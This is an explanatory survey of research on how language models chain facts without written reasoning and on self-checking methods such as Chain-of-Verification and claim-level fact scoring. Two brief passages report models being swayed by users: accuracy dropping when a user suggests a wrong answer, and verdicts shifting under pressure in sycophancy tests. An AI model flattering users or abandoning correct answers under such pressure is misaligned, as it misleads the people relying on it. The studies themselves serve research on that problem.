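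Smaller models can fail to chain facts even when the facts are in the prompt. A November 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models* gave models three people's birth years and three sentences, each saying that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. It then asked for the birth year of one of these other people. Models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing. Larger commercial models do not have this difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors on two-hop and three-hop questions when the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated them.

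In a final experiment, Balesni and colleagues joined an invented fact to a real one. For example, they trained Llama 3 8B on the fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. If it could recall both facts whenever it answered correctly, it combined them in 20 ÷ 65, or about 31%, of the chains it could have answered. That leaves a large gap of about 69%, but the model could not have memorised these answers, so it must sometimes combine facts internally.

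Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model has to use the bridge entity in two ways. It learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, and to start from "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The hidden state that makes the model write a name may not be one it can use to look up a fact. But they could not explain why one real fact was enough for the model to combine the two.

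### Practice at combining facts

More recent experiments offer an explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on facts made of arbitrary symbols. The training text contained every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions. The table calls these facts "practised". The test used new combinations:

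| First fact in the chain | Second fact in the chain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practised | Practised | Perfect accuracy after long training |
| Not practised | Practised | Partial improvement, later in training |
| Practised | Not practised | Near chance |
| Not practised | Not practised | Near chance |

A fact that the model had seen only on its own could eventually serve as the first fact in a chain but never as the last. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the different roles of the lower and upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, which links the two facts, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They have never learned to do this for a fact seen only on its own.

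They tested this by using a simple linear formula to predict the model's final hidden state from the one at layer 5. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts, as expected if the upper layers do little more than translate, but much worse for two-hop questions. Extra training that taught the upper layers to look up the unpractised facts largely solved the problem. A looped design, which passes the hidden state through the same layers twice, also largely solved it, because the second lookup can use the layers that already handle simple questions.

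Venuto and Venuto got a similar result with the same kind of small model by changing only the training text. They added a second copy of each fact, with a meaningless token in front to put the fact where the end of a chain would be. Accuracy on chains of unpractised facts rose from near zero to 100%. This worked only when both groups of facts appeared in the new format and the training text also contained some two-hop questions. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can therefore learn to combine facts it has only seen alone, at least with a vocabulary of 200 symbols.

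If the same holds for large models, it would explain the puzzle that Balesni and colleagues left open. Ordinary text contains many phrases like "the creator of the language used in this project", which give a model practice at looking up a language's creator from a description of the language. The model gets no such practice with the birthplace of an invented character.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied chains in which the first fact is new and the second is old. Shi trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on altered facts, for example that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models repeated the new facts 97% to 100% of the time. But they correctly answered questions such as "Who is the head of state of that person's country?" only about 30% of the time, compared with just over 50% for the same chains with the original facts.

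The hidden state at the phrase describing the person's country was no closer to "Japan" than it had been before training. Shi replaced it with the model's hidden state for the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence. This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from under 30% to about 54%. Inserting the hidden state for the old country or an unrelated one did not help. Shi then added a training objective that moves the description's hidden state towards the one for the new country's name. With this objective, Qwen2.5 answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% with its original facts.

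The replacement also raised accuracy from 51% to 68% on questions about facts that Qwen2.5 already had, so a poorly represented bridge entity causes some ordinary failures too. It does not cause all of them, because almost a third of the answers were still wrong with the correct bridge in place, even though the models in the study recalled 86% to 91% of the second facts when asked directly.

### Chained questions without written reasoning

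Frontier models have become much better at answering chained questions immediately. One test set uses questions that link unrelated facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4 and 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. On four-hop questions, these models did about as well as chance.

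The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that ended with filler, a count from 1 to 300. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. The Gemini figures are less certain because users cannot switch off the model's reasoning. The test started the model's reply for it and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back, so the scores are too high if some reasoning went unreported.

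Missing knowledge barely affects these results. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the separate facts right, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4, so its compositionality gap on two-hop questions is around 70% or more.

Language models have much more trouble using one answer to find the next than recalling two facts at once. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when asked to add two numbers it had to recall, such as an atomic number and an age at death, but 36% of the time when asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. The model can easily name an element from its atomic number when asked that as a separate question.

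Later models can follow longer chains. In September 2026, Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, running each question at least 20 times with reasoning switched off. Several questions asked for an element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one after whom a capital city's airport is named, and the question identified the capital more or less directly:

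| How the question identified the capital | GPT-6 Astra (% correct) | GPT-5.6 Sol (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By name, as Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Every version has the same answer, and Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew longer. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test is informal, and Subramani wrote the questions and selected the most instructive ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about chained questions in general. But the difference between the two models is far too large to be chance.

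Subramani suspects that Astra's improvement comes from a looped design like the one Zhang and colleagues tested. A looped model can use the facts stored in its lower layers again after it has found the bridge entity. Subramani says OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence, not to the loops. Raschka's article on looped transformers, from the same month, treats the details of Astra's design as rumour.

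Broader tests point to a similar jump. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured how long people need for tasks that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. Across 43 benchmarks, including mathematics and coding, this time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and it had doubled roughly every year since 2019 for frontier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because the existing tasks are too short to test Astra well.

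### Writing out the bridge entity

When a model writes "Yoko Ono's spouse was John Lennon", Lennon's name becomes part of its input. The model then searches for his birthplace from a name, starting in the lowest layer, as it would for the simple question "Where was John Lennon born?" The order in which the model stores the two facts no longer matters, nor does whether it has practised using the birthplace as the last step of a chain. This is why the models that Balesni and colleagues trained went from chance to high accuracy when they reasoned in writing.

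A reasoning model does much of what self-ask prompting was designed to do, without a special prompt. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress in AI capabilities since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 96.8% shows that explicit decomposition now has little left to correct in short two-hop questions about well-known facts. But if the model writes down the wrong bridge entity, the rest of its reasoning will usually build on that mistake.

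Spelling out the sub-questions can still help weaker models. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models questions that required two documents, sometimes in different languages. With English questions and documents, Gemma 3 27B had answered both sub-questions correctly in 14% of the cases where its final answer was wrong. The highest figure for any language was 18%. These are shares of the wrong answers, like the 15 out of 50 in the invented example, so they cannot be compared with compositionality gaps.

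Telling the model to think step by step corrected only some of these failures. Meng and colleagues then gave the model the sub-questions one at a time and had it use its answers to reach a conclusion. On the failed questions, the average F1 score, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, rose from 7.16% to 39.77%. The starting score was bound to be low because the researchers had selected questions the model got wrong, but scores also rose on the full set of questions, where this selection played no part. The dataset included the sub-questions, whereas in normal use a person or the model has to work them out.

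The sub-questions are not a reliable test of the final answer. Among the whole questions Gemma answered correctly, it got the sub-question about the bridge entity wrong 7% of the time when everything was in English, and 33% of the time when the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language. A checker that rejected an answer whenever the model failed a sub-question would reject these correct answers.

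Decomposition helps more when a chain is hidden in a longer text. A biography of Yoko Ono might mention "her husband's home city" and name the wrong one, and even a model that reasons before it writes may not have worked through that detail. The verification question "Where was Yoko Ono's husband born?" would make the model solve the same chain again. It is better to ask who her husband was and, separately, where John Lennon was born. The two answers also show which fact is wrong, and a person or a search engine can look up each one.

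## How a model checks its own draft with separate questions

In Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), a model writes verification questions about its own draft, answers them without using a search engine or any other outside source, and then corrects the draft. The method works only if the model can correctly answer a short question about a fact it got wrong in the draft.

### The procedure

Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the method with the request for politicians born in New York:

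1. The model drafts an answer in the usual way. The list begins with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It reads the request and the draft, and writes questions that could expose mistakes, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions. Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens, New York City, and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It compares the answers with the draft. Chicago and Boston contradict the list, and Queens agrees with it.
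5. It writes a new list, which keeps Trump and leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg.

The same model does every step. Most experiments used Llama 65B, which was not trained to follow instructions, so each prompt included worked examples for it to imitate. In the biography test, the prompt for the last step described the verification answers as coming "from another source", although the model had written them itself.

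The questions have to test what the draft states. In another of the paper's examples, a draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The verification question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the model answers 1836. The paper treats this as an inconsistency, but both dates are right, because Texas broke away from Mexico in 1836 and joined the United States nine years later. A model that compared only the years would delete a true statement.

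### What the model can see

CoVe has four versions, which differ mainly in what the model can see when it answers a verification question. The last column counts the prompts needed for *n* questions, including one for the draft and one for the final answer:

| Version | Text in view, apart from worked examples | Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | The request, the draft, and the questions and answers so far | 3 |
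| Two-step | All the questions and the answers so far | 4 |
| Factored | One question | *n* + 3 |
| Factor+revise | One question | 2*n* + 3 |

Factor+revise uses an extra prompt for each question to compare the answer with the matching statement in the draft. The model labels the statement consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent. In the other versions, the model has to detect contradictions while it writes the final answer. A biography with 17 facts and one question per fact would take 20 prompts in the factored version and 37 in factor+revise. The prompts for separate questions are short and can run at the same time.

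Hiding the draft matters because language models tend to repeat what is already in the prompt. If the draft lists Bloomberg as a New Yorker, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where he was born. The two-step version removes the draft, but a wrong answer to one question can still affect the next. The factored version prevents this, but the wording of a question can still repeat a mistake from the draft, as in "When did Bloomberg leave his native New York?"

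The term "factored" comes from Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They wanted a model's written reasoning to reflect how it actually reached its answer. Their model split a question into sub-questions and answered each in a new prompt. If a sub-question depended on an earlier answer, the model filled that answer in before asking it. A final prompt combined the results. They tested a relative of Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, and then tested how much its accuracy changed when the prompt contained a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer:

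| Method | Accuracy (%) | Change with a misleading cue (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0 | −11.3 |
| Sub-questions in one prompt | 85.6 | −16.0 |
| Sub-questions in separate prompts | 81.8 | −3.6 |

Splitting the question protected the model only when the sub-questions were answered in separate prompts, but this lowered its normal accuracy by about four points compared with step-by-step reasoning. The model also sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own, so the researchers adjusted their worked examples to discourage this.

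### Results with Llama 65B

On the 56 Wikidata list questions, every version of CoVe removed most of the false names and about a third of the true ones:

| Version | True names per list | False names per list | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.17 |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.32 |

The test is too small to rank the versions. The factored lists contained about 66 names in total, so their precision has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The two-step lists had only about six fewer false names in total than the factored lists.

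A second list test used 55 Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. Precision rose from 0.12 to 0.15 with the joint version, 0.21 with the two-step version and 0.22 with the factored version. The published counts for the two-step version, 0.50 true and 0.52 false names per list, would give a precision of 0.49 rather than 0.21, so at least one of the three published numbers is wrong.

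MultiSpanQA has questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. On 418 of them, the F1 score rose from 0.39 to 0.46 with the joint version and 0.48 with the factored one. The factored version raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting wrong answers cannot raise recall, so the model must also have added correct ones. Adding them is easier here than in the politician lists, because the answer to "In what year?" can replace a wrong year in the draft, whereas learning that Bloomberg was born in Boston does not supply another politician born in New York.

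Biographies also became more accurate. FActScore, the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying the two gives the approximate number of supported facts in each biography:

| Version | FActScore (%) | Facts | Supported | Unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
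| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor+revise halved the number of unsupported facts and lost only about half a supported fact per biography, while the factored version lost almost two. Both answered the questions the same way, so the explicit comparison seems to help largely by stopping the model from deleting true statements.

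Shorter text alone probably does not explain the higher score. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut Llama 2 70B Chat's biographies to ten sentences, its score rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%. With factor+revise, Llama 65B also scored higher than ChatGPT's 58.7%. But ChatGPT's biographies contained 34.7 facts on average. About 20 of those were supported, more than twice as many as in Llama 65B's biographies.

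The joint version scored lowest among the CoVe versions on all four tests. Each difference is small, but together they support hiding the draft.

### From the accuracy of the checks to the precision of the list

Llama 65B answered about 70% of the verification questions correctly on the Wikidata test. A short calculation shows how much improvement to expect from this. Start with the average draft, which has 0.59 true names and 2.95 false ones, and suppose that the model judges each name correctly 70% of the time. It then keeps 70% of the true names and 30% of the false ones:

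- true names kept = 0.59 × 0.7 ≈ 0.41
- false names kept = 2.95 × 0.3 ≈ 0.89
- precision = 0.41 ÷ (0.41 + 0.89) ≈ 0.32

The factored version had the same precision, keeping 0.38 true names and 0.79 false ones. At 70% accuracy, the check multiplies the ratio of true to false names by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, so a model that makes four times as many correct statements in one format as in another does not get lists that are four times as precise. At 90% accuracy, the check would multiply the ratio by nine and raise precision to 0.64, and at 50% it would leave precision unchanged.

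The calculation assumes that the model judges true and false names equally well. This is roughly right, since the factored version kept 64% of the true names and removed 73% of the false ones. The calculation also assumes that the revision adds no new names, and that a mistake in the draft does not make the same mistake more likely in the check.

The close match is partly luck, because the 70% refers to birthplaces, not to judgments about the list. A wrong birthplace can still correctly rule a name out. If the model wrongly says that Bloomberg was born in Chicago, he still comes off the New York list, since only the answer "New York" would keep him on it. If the model's wrong answers were scattered over many cities, it should have removed nearly everyone born outside New York.

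27% of the false names remained in the revised list. The model may have repeated its original mistake when asked about the person alone, or kept the name despite answering correctly. Some of the names may also have belonged to people with the right birthplace but the wrong profession, whom a question about birthplace cannot rule out. Dhuliawala and colleagues do not report how often each of these happened.

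The same check would be much less useful on a good draft. Suppose a list has 90 true names and 10 false ones. At 70% accuracy, the check removes 7 of the false names and 27 of the true ones. Precision rises from 90% to 95%, but the list loses 30% of its true names. As models write more accurate drafts, their checks have to become more accurate too, or checking will do more harm than good.

### How to word the questions

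Verification questions can be open ("Where was Michael Bloomberg born?") or ask for a yes or no ("Was Michael Bloomberg born in New York?"). Dhuliawala and colleagues compared both kinds, and a fixed template that asked whether each name answers the original question, on the Wikipedia category lists. Precision without any check was 0.12.

| Verification questions | Precision, joint | Precision, factored |
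| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed yes/no template | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Open questions did better than yes/no questions only when the model could not see the draft. A likely reason is that a yes/no question repeats the draft's claim, so the model sees the claim even in a new prompt. However, the difference of 0.03 comes from only 55 lists and may be due to chance. The answer to an open question can also replace a mistake in the draft, whereas "no" only shows that there is one.

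The paper also gives examples of GPT-3.5 agreeing with false statements. When asked when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, it correctly answered July 29, 1957, but when asked whether he was born on July 27, 1957, it answered yes. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then wrote in the same reply that he was born at a hospital in Washington.

Newer models do not necessarily lean towards "yes". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts in several wordings, for example a neutral choice between whether a clause was valid or void, and a yes/no question about whether it was valid. In English, all five models rejected the statement more often in the yes/no version, with GPT-4o's share of rejections rising from 37% to 63%.

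Braun's results fit a tendency to reject statements better than a preference for the word "no". Braun concludes that models favour the word whatever it means, because they also gave many "no" answers when asked whether they disagreed with a statement. But answering "no" to that question means accepting the statement, and the paper compares these answers with rejections in the neutral version. If we match the answers by meaning, all five models again rejected the statement more often than in the neutral version. In a fact-check, a tendency to reject statements would remove more false claims but also more true ones.

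The direction of the bias can differ from model to model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten frontier models in 1.35 million trials and found that the bias was widespread but took a different form in each model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures it with pairs of opposite questions, such as whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says yes to exactly one of them, so:

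bias = P(yes to "wrong?") + P(yes to "acceptable?") − 1

A positive value means the model says "yes" too often, and a negative value means it says "no" too often. Pressuring the models to change their verdicts moved the bias clearly towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and type of pressure, and towards "yes" in nine. These are moral questions, and a model may be less easily swayed on facts. A fact-checker who needs yes/no answers could still use the same method by asking both whether a date is right and whether it is wrong.

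### Later tests of Chain-of-Verification

The gains have not carried over well to newer models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, applied factor+revise to two Llama 3.1 models. They scored the answers with VeriScore, which splits a text into claims and checks them against Google search results. Its F1 score counts recall as well as precision, and an answer needs a set number of supported claims for full recall. These are the F1 scores for the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on four sets of prompts:

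| Prompts | No check | CoVe | CoVe with retrieved text | Retrieved text, no CoVe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact | 64.3 | 63.8 | 67.4 | 72.7 |
| Fava | 52.0 | 49.5 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFact | 63.8 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| Biography | 37.1 | 37.7 | 38.2 | 43.8 |

CoVe lowered the score on three of the four sets. It hurt the smaller Llama 3.1 8B more, lowering its LongFact score from 63.1 to 44.1. Chen and colleagues explain that CoVe often produced short answers with high precision but much lower recall. Short answers were a poor fit for the prompts, which called for as many specific details as possible. GPT-4o, judging helpfulness, preferred the 70B model's CoVe answers to its unchecked ones in only 31% to 39% of cases. Giving the model relevant text before it wrote worked better than having it draft from memory and use such text only for the checks.

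The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. For biographies, VeriScore required 43 supported claims for full recall. Applying that standard to the 2023 results for Llama 65B gives:

- draft: precision 55.9%, recall 9.3 ÷ 43 ≈ 22%, F1 ≈ 31%
- factor+revise: precision 71.4%, recall 8.8 ÷ 43 ≈ 20%, F1 ≈ 32%

These figures are approximate because the two measures split text into claims differently. Still, a 15-point gain in precision almost disappears in a combined score that weights precision and recall equally, because both versions cover only about a fifth of the required facts. Someone who needs a short, reliable text may prefer the checked version, but someone who wants a detailed report may prefer the unchecked draft.

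Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared CoVe with other self-correction methods. On HotpotQA, where most questions require two facts, CoVe raised average accuracy from 80.8% to 83.0%. Simply asking the models to think step by step raised it to 83.3%. CoVe lowered accuracy on common-sense questions by 1.4 points and raised it on arithmetic word problems by 5.8 points.

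CoVe's largest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 37.4%. GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing would score 25%. The starting score was below that, which suggests some of the gain came from models giving answers in a usable form.

Tie and colleagues also counted how often CoVe changed right answers to wrong ones. They collected right and wrong answers from different models and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet apply CoVe to them. On HotpotQA, it corrected 52.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. Claude's own accuracy on HotpotQA was 88.3%. If the same rates applied to its own answers, then out of every 100 questions:

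- wrong answers corrected = 11.7 × 0.521 ≈ 6.1
- right answers spoiled = 88.3 × 0.067 ≈ 5.9

The corrections and the new errors almost cancel out. Averaged over three sets of questions, CoVe corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right answers wrong. At those rates, it would lower the accuracy of any model that was right more than about 84% of the time. The real threshold may be lower, since Claude may correct another model's mistakes more easily than its own.

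Another drawback is that CoVe uses more tokens. On mathematics problems, it used 2,019 tokens per question, compared with 791 for a direct answer and 1,804 for step-by-step reasoning. Its accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 68.5% for a direct answer and 69.5% for step-by-step reasoning. The usage table lists only one call to the model for CoVe, so the model must have done every step in a single prompt with the draft in view. These mathematics results therefore don't measure the effect of answering verification questions without seeing the draft.

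### Models that reason before they answer

A model that reasons before it answers can already question and correct a draft inside its reasoning. Tie and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that such models gain little from further self-correction. Their main example, DeepSeek-V3, normally answers without a long reasoning stage, but they class it as a reasoning model because it learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. QwQ-32B, which does reason at length, improved with self-correction on most of their tests. These results also average CoVe with other correction methods.

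When a model checks its work within a single stretch of reasoning, the earlier draft stays in view, as in the joint version, and this can make its answers much less accurate. In *Contextual Drag*, the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B answered 67.6% of a set of difficult exam questions correctly when it started from nothing, but only 42.3% when it was given one incorrect attempt and told to verify it first. Telling models that the attempt was wrong prevented significant drops on these knowledge questions, though not on mathematics or science, but a model checking its own draft isn't told whether the draft is wrong.

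Repeated revision steadily worsened the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's results, while taking the most common of several independent answers improved them. Frontier models were more robust. On one set of 13 competition mathematics problems, a wrong attempt lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%, but on another set it barely affected either model. The study did not test these two models on factual questions.

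These results suggest that independent answering could still help reasoning models, but no published test appears to compare the joint and factored versions on a frontier model. Reasoning should also make the verification answers more accurate. Gekhman and colleagues compared three models with reasoning on and off and found no sign that it helped more on complex questions than on simple ones. Only about a tenth of the questions were complex, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

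There is also little evidence that better reasoning makes a model's facts less reliable. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 58 sources for such a tradeoff and found no matched comparison showing that a change improved a model's reasoning while making its facts less reliable.

Asking sub-questions before writing an answer also seems to help weaker models most. In *SQuARE* (Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues, 2025), models received relevant Wikipedia text, wrote and answered three questions about the topic, and then answered the original question. Llama 3.2 3B scored 31.5% on HotpotQA with this method, compared with 26.5% using step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o scored 46.7% with both methods. It gained four points on a set of trivia questions but nothing on a set of ambiguous ones. Asking five or ten questions instead of three did not consistently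 improve Llama 3.1 8B's scores.

### Training a model to check itself

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to make checking part of their normal response. Their method, VeriFY, builds each training example in these steps:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A more capable model writes a verification question, for instance by rephrasing the original or asking about something that follows from the answer.
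3. The first model answers the verification question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the verification question and answer in view.
5. A judge decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and if not, with a refusal to answer.

The researchers then train the model on these examples. In one version, they do not train it to produce the false answers, so that it does not learn them as facts. The trained model writes the whole sequence in a single response, which avoids the many prompts of the factored version. But this means the model has its first answer in context during the check, even though the training examples came from independent answers.

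The table compares this version with the untrained models and with a simpler method, which asks the same question several times and declines to answer if the results disagree:

| Model and method | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Repeated answers | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| VeriFY | 74.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 67.1 | 32.2 | 0.8 |
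| Repeated answers | 54.9 | 6.9 | 38.1 |
| VeriFY | 60.9 | 9.8 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 79.9 | 14.8 | 5.3 |
| Repeated answers | 58.4 | 2.1 | 39.5 |
| VeriFY | 75.0 | 10.1 | 15.0 |

VeriFY worked well for Gemma, removing 12.3 points of wrong answers and only 2.7 points of correct ones. Asking repeatedly worked almost as well. For Llama, VeriFY removed 4.7 points of wrong answers and 4.9 points of correct ones. Llama made fewer mistakes to begin with, so the check had fewer to remove, as in the example of the list with 90 true names.

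Altinisik and colleagues discarded training examples in which the model gave a wrong answer and then confirmed it, so the model was not trained on the mistakes that this kind of check misses. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that CoVe has the same weakness in specialised fields such as engineering, where the model's knowledge may be incomplete or out of date.

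Other methods use independent answers to score a text instead of rewriting it. *IUQ* (2026) splits a long answer into claims and asks the model questions about each one without showing it the original text. The model then estimates how strongly its answers contradict that claim and the ones before it. A claim with no contradictions gets the full score of 1, and a low score suggests that the model made the claim up to fit the surrounding text. The score measures consistency, so a falsehood that the model repeats consistently also gets a 1.

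*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) checks claims without asking any questions. It judges each claim from signals inside the model, such as hidden states or word probabilities, while the model processes the text. This avoids a search, which can add several seconds per claim. The method uses neither the original request nor the rest of the answer, so each claim has to make sense on its own, as in "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" rather than "It is located in Paris."

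## Splitting a text into claims and checking them against evidence

To check an answer against outside evidence, a program usually works in five steps. Take the sentence "Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", a shortened version of an example that Tran, Mai and Le use in *CREDENCE* (2026):

1. The program extracts the sub-claims. Here they are that Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and that "he" received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921.
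2. It rewrites each sub-claim so that a reader can understand it alone, for instance by replacing "he" with "Albert Einstein".
3. It retrieves evidence for each one, usually from Wikipedia or a web search.
4. A language model, or a smaller model built for the purpose, judges whether the evidence supports the sub-claim.
5. The program combines the verdicts into a result for the sentence or the whole text.

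The last two steps can be done in different ways. Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a strict judge would reject the second sub-claim and a lenient one would accept it. If the judge rejects it, a program that averages the verdicts scores the sentence at 50%, while one that requires every sub-claim to pass marks the sentence false.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore, by Min and colleagues, measures factual precision. For an answer *y* that splits into a set *A* of atomic facts, the formula is:

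f(*y*) = (1 ÷ |*A*|) × sum of s(*a*) over all facts *a* in *A*

Here |*A*| is the number of facts, and s(*a*) is 1 if the chosen source supports fact *a* and 0 if it does not. The average over a model's answers weights every answer equally, whatever its length. If one biography has 8 supported facts out of 10 and another has 30 out of 50, the model's score is 70%, although the source supports only 63% of the 60 facts.

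SAFE, a 2024 method by Jerry Wei and colleagues, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search and by default sends five queries for each fact. It also adds a step that rewrites each fact to stand alone and another that discards facts irrelevant to the question. Because precision alone rewards short answers, SAFE sets a target number of facts, *K*, and measures recall against it:

- recall at *K* = supported facts ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1
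- F1 at *K* = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with 30 supported and 10 unsupported facts has a precision of 75%. If *K* is 60, its recall is 50% and its F1 score is 60%. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger point out in *TriQua* (2026) that the choice of *K* is subjective.

VeriScore, also from 2024, keeps the search engine and the target number. It splits and rewrites the text in a single step, using neighbouring sentences for context, and extracts only verifiable statements. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) compare FActScore's and VeriScore's instructions on a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. FActScore's instructions produced eight sub-claims, including "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which makes no sense alone. VeriScore's instructions produced five clear sub-claims but dropped the passage's final sentence,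 about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

### Agreement with human markers

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4o's biographies with a cheaper procedure, BAFE. Only if a Wikipedia page does not support a fact does BAFE rewrite it to stand alone and send a single query to Google. Three people with full access to the internet also judged 786 facts from biographies, and the researchers compared each method with the majority verdict:

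| Method | Agreement with people (%) | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 70.0 | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5 | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3 | $0.07 | 7.2 |

At these rates, checking the study's 915 biographies one at a time would take about 109 hours and cost $61 with BAFE, compared with about 438 hours and $451 with SAFE.

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons why BAFE agreed with people more often than SAFE despite searching less. A Wikipedia page provides more context than the short extracts in search results, and SAFE's repeated queries often returned duplicates or distracting material.

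The comparison puts FActScore at a disadvantage, because the human markers could look anywhere while FActScore relied on one Wikipedia page. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty included the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page mentions this but Flaherty's does not, so "unsupported" was the right verdict by FActScore's definition.

Agreement rates also depend on how many of the facts are true. GPT-4o's biographies in the same study were over 90% accurate. If the 786 facts came from similar texts, a program that approved everything would have agreed with the markers about 90% of the time. The table is therefore weak evidence of how well each method catches false statements.

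Some systems skip the search and check an answer against passages that the model quotes. This works only if the quotations are real. In *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), six models answered questions about veterinary medicine with quotations from research articles. About 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotations matched the cited lines word for word, but more than 14% of Mistral Small 4's contained invented text.

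### Whether smaller claims are easier to judge

A short sub-claim gives the judge less to compare at once, so it should be easier to judge correctly. But splitting a text into more sub-claims means the program has to find evidence for each one and judge it, and a mistake on any of them can make the final result wrong.

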